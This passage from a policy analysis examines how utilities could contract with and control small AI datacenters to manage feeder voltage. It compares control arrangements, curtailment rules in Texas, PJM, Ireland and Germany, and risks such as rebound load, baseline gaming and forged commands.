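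Their cost estimates show that flexibility alone does little to protect other customers. Each gigawatt of new datacenters adds $764 million a year to the cost of generation in PJM. Making a fifth of the load interruptible avoids $78 million of that, about a tenth. The datacenters' energy payments cover another $329 million, and requiring them to pay for their own firm capacity covers $326 million. A rule that required flexibility but not the capacity purchase would leave other customers paying much of the cost.

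Even the capacity purchase may protect other customers less than the study suggests, because the datacenter can contract with solar and wind projects that are already waiting to connect. If a project would have gone ahead anyway, the datacenter is taking capacity that other customers could have bought, and the price they pay still rises.

Such omissions are in dispute in North Carolina. *Duke Energy's Latest Lie* (Heilman, 2026), a news release from the advocacy group NC WARN, attacks an October settlement between the utility Duke Energy and large technology companies. According to the release, the deal covers lines and other grid equipment but not new power plants, and the developers provide guarantees instead of paying for the upgrades in advance. NC WARN opposes the datacenters, but its distinction between lines and power plants matters because generation can cost far more than a connection.

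A datacenter operator that loses about $900 of revenue per megawatt each hour will want to be paid at least that much to cut power use, unless it can do the work later. Agora Energiewende estimates that requiring European datacenters to be flexible in 1.5% of hours would save €500 million a year by 2035, with about 1 TWh of managed demand. That saving works out to €500 per MWh, which is too little to pay for lost computing but perhaps enough to pay for delayed work.

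The saving per MWh can be much higher when shortages are rarer. In the PJM simulation, firm capacity costs $1,116 per megawatt per day, or about $407,000 a year, although PJM's current price cap is lower. A site that avoids buying a megawatt of capacity by cutting its load for 32 hours saves almost $13,000 for each MWh it does not use.

On a feeder, the utility has cheaper options. A $40,600 set of regulators costs about $4,100 a year over 20 years at 8%. If regulators can solve the voltage problem, the utility has no reason to pay a datacenter more than $4,100 a year. The simulated site would lose that amount in less than seven hours, even at the low price for computing.

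Utilities have long offered factories a lower tariff in exchange for accepting interruptions. Norris and colleagues note that California's base interruptible programmes limit these to 180 hours a year or ten events a month. The customer gets the discount whether or not the utility interrupts its supply, which suits a datacenter that wants predictable costs. A flat discount for help with feeder voltage is hard to justify unless the utility can name the upgrade that the site's flexibility avoids.

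Trabish reported in June 2026 that utilities and datacenter companies had begun to trade faster connections for flexible power use but still lacked common operating guidelines. On a shared feeder, the best first contract would probably connect the datacenter sooner if it paid for the regulator, inverter or line it needs and limited its power until the utility had installed it.

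## Who gives the orders, and what can go wrong

A contract that limits a datacenter's power must also specify who decides how much the site draws from minute to minute. The site could respond to the voltage at its own connection, follow a limit from the utility, obey a direct command, or react to a price. Governments and grid operators have begun to claim authority over large loads, but nearly all of it covers regional electricity shortages rather than feeder voltage.

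### Four ways to divide the control

If the 5 MW datacenter at the end of the worked example's line reacts to local voltage alone, its software follows a rule that the utility approved in advance, as Chen and Zhang's controller does. This needs no communication link, but the site can't measure voltage elsewhere on the feeder. A datacenter halfway along a line could therefore measure 0.96 pu and do nothing while a house at the far end received 0.94 pu.

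Under the second arrangement, the utility works out how much the feeder can carry and sends the site a limit. The site's operator decides whether to meet it by shrinking batches, slowing GPUs or discharging a battery. The utility needs to set a minimum as well as a maximum, because until the voltage regulator adjusts, the example site can draw at most 3 MW in the undervoltage case and must draw at least 2 MW on the sunny day.

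A utility that controls the load directly can open a breaker or send instructions to the site's equipment. Direct control is more certain but cruder, because the utility doesn't know which jobs can stop without harm. Opening the breaker on the sunny day would remove all 5 MW and raise the voltage to 1.07 pu.

The last arrangement leaves the decision to the datacenter and changes what it pays. A contract might charge a high rate for any demand above 3 MW on winter evenings, which needs no live signal. A live price can also work, as in PJM's category called price-responsive demand, which FERC (2026) quotes as giving a "predictable automated response to varying wholesale electricity prices". But low voltage at the end of one feeder doesn't change wholesale prices, so the utility would need a separate price for each feeder.

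| Arrangement | Data to share | Who probably bears the loss | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local voltage only | The control rule and its settings, once | Utility for the neighbours' voltage; datacenter for its own delayed work | No effect, because there is no link |
| Limit from the utility | The limit one way, metered power the other | Datacenter if it breaks the limit; utility if the limit was wrong | Site moves to an agreed default |
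| Direct command | Live power, equipment status and which loads can stop | Datacenter for interrupted work; utility for a wrong command, as far as its tariff allows | Equipment stays as it was until someone acts on site |
| Price or contract | The price or timetable, and metered energy | Utility if the response is too small | Site keeps to the last price or the timetable |

There is no standard contract for this, so the third column is a judgement based on who controls each decision. American utility tariffs commonly limit the utility's liability for interruptions to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A datacenter under direct command would therefore probably bear most of the cost of a mistaken order unless it negotiated better terms.

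The site needs a default power level for when it loses its communication link. Shutting down would cause the overvoltage on the sunny day. In the worked example, any level between 2 and 3 MW keeps the voltage inside its band in both the undervoltage and the sunny-day case. The site could move gradually to a level in that range when it stops receiving a regular "still connected" message. The right default will differ between feeders and may change with the season, so the utility would have to calculate it for each site.

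Data sharing is harder for the OFO controller from the Michigan simulations, because it uses every voltage on the feeder and the latency of every model. A utility may not want to share readings from other customers' connections, and an AI company may not want to disclose how it runs its models. They could avoid sharing this data by splitting the calculation. The utility would keep the voltages and compute one number per phase for each site, showing how much an extra megawatt there would worsen or relieve the violations. The datacenter would weigh that number against its own throughput and latency data, which it would keep private, when deciding how much power to use. The published simulations gave each datacenter's controller all the data, so they don't show how well the split would work over a real network.

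According to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*, NERC already asks in its May alert for larger sites' expected ramp rates and on-site generation, and whether they do training or inference. NERC also wants voice or remote-control links so that grid operators can issue instructions in an emergency. The article leaves open who would pay for the links and recorders, and how much proprietary data a datacenter would have to disclose.

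### Existing powers to curtail datacenters

Texas has the clearest law, though it deals with power shortages. Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, covers loads of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when ERCOT orders rotating outages, with exceptions for some critical industrial and gas facilities. In an emergency, after reasonable notice, ERCOT can also require sites with backup generators to run them or reduce their load. A separate paid service, also for shortages, gives participants at least 24 hours' notice.

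PJM sought a similar power and mostly failed to get it. In January, its board planned to curtail new large loads that had not brought their own generation before it called on emergency demand response (PJM (2026)). By June, PJM had replaced mandatory cuts with a registry and voluntary commitments, because stakeholders disputed its authority and it feared long litigation (PJM (2026)). In July, the board announced that mandatory reductions were back, with payment for verified performance (Conboy (2026), *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path*).

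Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* describes the plan that PJM filed on August 13. The plan applied to sites with a peak of at least 50 MW that entered service after June 1, 2027, and only to the part of their load that new capacity didn't cover. In a shortage, PJM would first use available generation and demand response that customers offer for economic reasons, then cut certain exports and non-firm transmission service. It would call on the new loads next, and then on customers in its ordinary pre-emergency programme.

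FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Datacenters are mostly retail customers, and states regulate retail service. FERC accepted only the 50 MW definition of a large load and the registry, which took effect on October 12, according to an investor newsletter (Gayed 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). The registry will record each site's location, peak demand, planned growth and backup generation. It gives PJM no power to curtail anyone, although Aton (2026) called it a *data center registry with teeth* in July.

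PJM did briefly have such a power in an emergency. During the July heat waves, the US Department of Energy let it order cuts to datacenters and other large loads with backup generation, as a last resort before other customers lost supply. On the evening of July 2, PJM warned those sites that they might have to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes. Hanson's *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* reports that PJM never gave the order. Such an order would need to stagger the sites' switch to generators. If the sites that took 3.8 GW off the grid on July 22 had spread the drop over 15 minutes, load would have fallen by about 250 MW a minute.

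On June 18, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large loads. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that the orders did not by themselves change any tariff. The major operators replied on November 16. PJM proposed to study new loads and new generators together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible load, customers' own capacity and clearer costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

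Customers can also agree to interruptible service when they connect. In June, FERC approved a service from the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, that connects large loads sooner but can cut their power when the grid is strained (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). PJM has to offer several services to datacenters located beside power plants, including a non-firm one that lasts until the network upgrades are complete, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). Some of these services require the site to have its own meter and an automatic scheme that limits how much power it draws under certain conditions (JD Supra, *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*).

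Since 2021, Ireland's regulator has had grid companies consider flexibility when deciding whether to connect a new datacenter, including whether it can bring its own generation and reduce its demand on request. A December 2025 policy requires new datacenters to provide generation or storage to match their demand. The aim is again to prevent shortages and relieve the transmission grid.

Germany's rules on household devices come closer to the feeder problem. Since January 2024, section 14a of the country's energy law has let local network operators reduce the power of new heat pumps, car chargers and similar equipment when their own lines or transformers are at risk of overload. The operator must leave each device at least 4.2 kW, and the customer pays lower network charges. The customer can let the operator control each device or have a home energy management system divide a total limit among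 them. The scheme doesn't cover datacenters on medium voltage, but it shows that a law can let a local utility set a limit and leave the customer to decide how to meet it.

| Measure | Who is covered | Notice | Status in early December 2026 | Problem addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Large loads of 75 MW or more | "Reasonable" for backup generation; 24 hours for the paid service | In force | Power shortage |
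| PJM curtailment plan | New loads of 50 MW or more without enough new capacity | Called in real time | Rejected by FERC | Power shortage |
| PJM registry | Loads of 50 MW or more | None; it only collects data | In effect since October 12 | Forecasting and planning |
| US emergency orders of July 2026 | Large loads with backup generation | 15 minutes to be ready | Expired; cuts never ordered | Shortage and overloaded transmission |
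| Irish connection policy | New datacenters, with some size limits | On request | In force | Shortage and transmission limits |
| German section 14a | New devices above 4.2 kW on low voltage | Live signal | In force | Overloaded local networks |

None of the American measures gives a utility a way to manage feeder voltage, and a 5 MW site falls below all of their size thresholds. But the ruling against PJM does little to prevent local coordination. A utility can limit a small datacenter to protect its neighbours by writing the limit into the connection agreement or a retail tariff, with its state commission's approval where the state requires it.

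### What the parties want

Many state politicians in PJM's area want compulsory cuts to large loads' power use. In June, the PJM Governors Collaborative (2026) urged PJM to restore a mandatory, region-wide programme for large loads without new capacity of their own. The PJM Legislators' Collaborative (2026), with members from 11 states and the District of Columbia, asked for such loads to be interruptible and excluded from the demand used to set capacity prices. PJM's independent market monitor went further, arguing in a complaint to FERC that PJM may refuse loads it can't serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint in March but acknowledged that it raised important issues (RTO Insider).

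Consumer advocates worry about cost at least as much as control. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM doesn't settle who pays for network upgrades. Curtailment wouldn't resolve that complaint, because a datacenter can obey every limit and still leave other customers paying for a new line.

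Companies that already sell demand response worry instead that a poor dispatch order could raise costs and drive existing participants out through "fatigue" from too many events. A newsletter from the industry group Advanced Energy United describes this argument. On a feeder, the equivalent would be a datacenter that quits the arrangement because the utility calls on it every evening instead of fixing the line.

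AI companies have generally offered to cooperate but kept the choice of method for themselves. PJM's June proposal quotes their commitment to "coordinate with grid operators to contribute to a more reliable grid", and the AI Energy Management Alliance wants a site's duties to be clear before it connects. Utilities have reason to want more than a promise, because they remain responsible for the neighbours' voltage whether or not the datacenter cooperates. A limit the utility can check with a meter would give both sides most of what they want.

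### Controllers that conflict or move together

A datacenter's controller can work against the utility's equipment if the two have different voltage targets. The old American guideline for regulators recommends about 1.017 pu, while Chen and Zhang's rule aims for 1.00 pu. If a regulator held 1.017 pu at the datacenter's connection, the site would keep drawing extra power to lower the voltage, and the regulator would keep stepping up to restore it. Both actions would be unnecessary, because the voltage was fine from the start. The Michigan controllers avoid this by acting on voltage only when it leaves the permitted band.

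Two datacenters' voltage corrections can also conflict. Suppose two 2.5 MW sites share the end of the example line, where the voltage is 0.93 pu. Each calculates that it should shed 2 MW to raise the voltage to 0.95. Both do, and the voltage rises to 0.97. Each then calculates that it can restore 2 MW, and when both do, the voltage falls back to 0.93. If the utility gave each site half the correction, each would shed 1 MW and the voltage would settle at 0.95. Smaller steps and a random wait before restoring load would also break the cycle, without any communication.

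Price signals can cause the same problem over a much larger area. Europe's grid frequency regularly shifts at the turn of the hour because many power plants change their output together to follow hourly trading schedules. Datacenters responding to the same five-minute price could cause similar shifts by changing their load together. Staggered start times and limits on ramping reduce the effect but slow the response. A separate price for each feeder would avoid the regional problem, though two sites on one feeder could still overreact together.

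### Late readings and returning load

Suppose the single 5 MW site measures 0.93 pu and sheds 2 MW, which is the right amount. If its voltage readings are three seconds old and its controller acts every second, the controller will order the same cut at least three times before the readings show the effect of the first. Those cuts total at least 6 MW, more than the whole site draws. The usual remedy is to take smaller steps or wait for a reading with a timestamp later than the last change. Either slows the controller, but a delay of a few seconds does little harm when the voltage is drifting over several minutes.

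Delayed work can bring the problem back. Suppose the site normally draws 4 MW and can draw up to 5 MW. If it sheds 2 MW for an hour and postpones the work, it has about 2 MWh to make up. It can catch up by drawing 1 MW more than normal for two hours, during which the voltage is 1% lower than usual. If the feeder's evening peak lasts three hours, this extra load falls within the same peak.

The utilities in the Phoenix trial dealt with this by forbidding the cluster to draw more power after an event than it had before. A site under that rule has to finish the delayed work when it would otherwise be idle, or lose it. Chen and Zhang's controller has the catch-up built into its formula, so it would need an extra restriction. A utility that sends a limit can keep it in place until the peak is over.

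### False baselines and missing flexibility

If a utility pays for each megawatt a datacenter sheds, someone has to estimate what the site would have drawn otherwise. The site can inflate this estimate, called the baseline. A datacenter that normally draws 3 MW could raise its draw to 5 MW with filler work during the hours that set the baseline, then return to 3 MW and collect payment for a 2 MW cut.

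In 2013, the owner of a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, settled a case over payments for reducing its demand on the grid. FERC alleged that the mill had turned down its own generator while the grid operator measured its baseline, which made its normal demand look larger. The mill was then paid for reductions that were only a return to ordinary operation, according to FERC. Datacenters also have generators, and their computing loads are hard for outsiders to predict. Random test calls and long measuring periods make this kind of gaming harder. A limit avoids it altogether, because the utility only has to check whether the meter stayed within the limit.

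The more serious worry is that a site won't be able to adjust its power enough when the feeder's voltage needs correcting. It may already be running at low power, or its operator may have switched to a model with a narrower power range without telling the utility.

Conventional equipment also fails when it is needed. Hanson reports that on July 2, forced outages at power plants in PJM reached 18,100 MW, compared with a seasonal rate of 12,800 MW, while demand response delivered roughly 6,100 MW. But a grid operator can draw on hundreds of plants and customers, whereas a feeder may have only one datacenter. PJM has proposed charges for demand response that fails to curtail, and a utility could do the same. A charge would give the datacenter operator a reason to keep some flexibility in reserve, but it wouldn't support the voltage when the site failed to respond. The utility could use unannounced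 tests to find out sooner whether the site can respond, and the contract could require the datacenter operator to report any change of model or hardware that narrows the range.

### Cyberattack on controllable load

Anyone who could forge commands to a datacenter could make its load jump at a harmful moment. On a feeder, one site is enough to cause a violation, as the sunny-day case shows. Small sites pose less risk to the wider grid. The roughly 25 inference sites planned near substations would total 125 to 500 MW if all were built at 5 to 20 MW each, which is at most a third of the load that Virginia lost in 2024 without endangering the grid. Large campuses that share one company's control software are a bigger concern, and a faulty update could have the same effect as an attack.

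Most of the safeguards are standard. The utility and the site can authenticate and timestamp every command, keep the control link off public networks, and update sites in stages. The site should also have limits that no remote command can change. On the example line, a ramp limit of 1 MW a minute would hold the voltage change to about 1% a minute. A regulator that takes a 0.625% step every 30 seconds could keep up after its initial delay.

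Such a limit would also prevent the fast response that makes workload control attractive. The site could allow an exception when its own voltage meter shows that a faster change would help. A forged command to shed load on the sunny day would then take effect slowly, because the local voltage was already above nominal. The meter and its software would also need protection.

### Which arrangement each objection counts against

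| Objection | Counts most against | Counts least against |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting controllers | Local response | Direct command, if the utility also coordinates its own equipment |
| Loads acting in step | A shared price | Separate limits for each site |
| Rebound | Price, or a local rule with built-in catch-up | A limit that stays in place |
| Late readings | Fast remote control, by limit or command | Local response |
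| False baselines | Payment for each reduction | A limit on metered power |
| Missing flexibility | Price | A limit with a battery or other backup behind it |
| Lost link or cyberattack | Direct command | Local response |

For a small datacenter on a feeder, a limit set by the utility and supplemented by a local voltage rule looks like the best of the four options. The utility could update the limit every few minutes, so a delay of a few seconds in its readings wouldn't matter. The local rule would respond between updates, and only when voltage is outside the permitted band. Direct command makes more sense as a last resort in a regional emergency, which is how Texas uses it.

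A limit still doesn't guarantee that the site will stay under it. If the site drew its full 5 MW despite a 3 MW limit, the example feeder's voltage would fall back to 0.93 pu until the voltage regulator responded. The utility should therefore have either enough regulator range to restore the voltage without the datacenter's help or a device that disconnects the excess load in stages.
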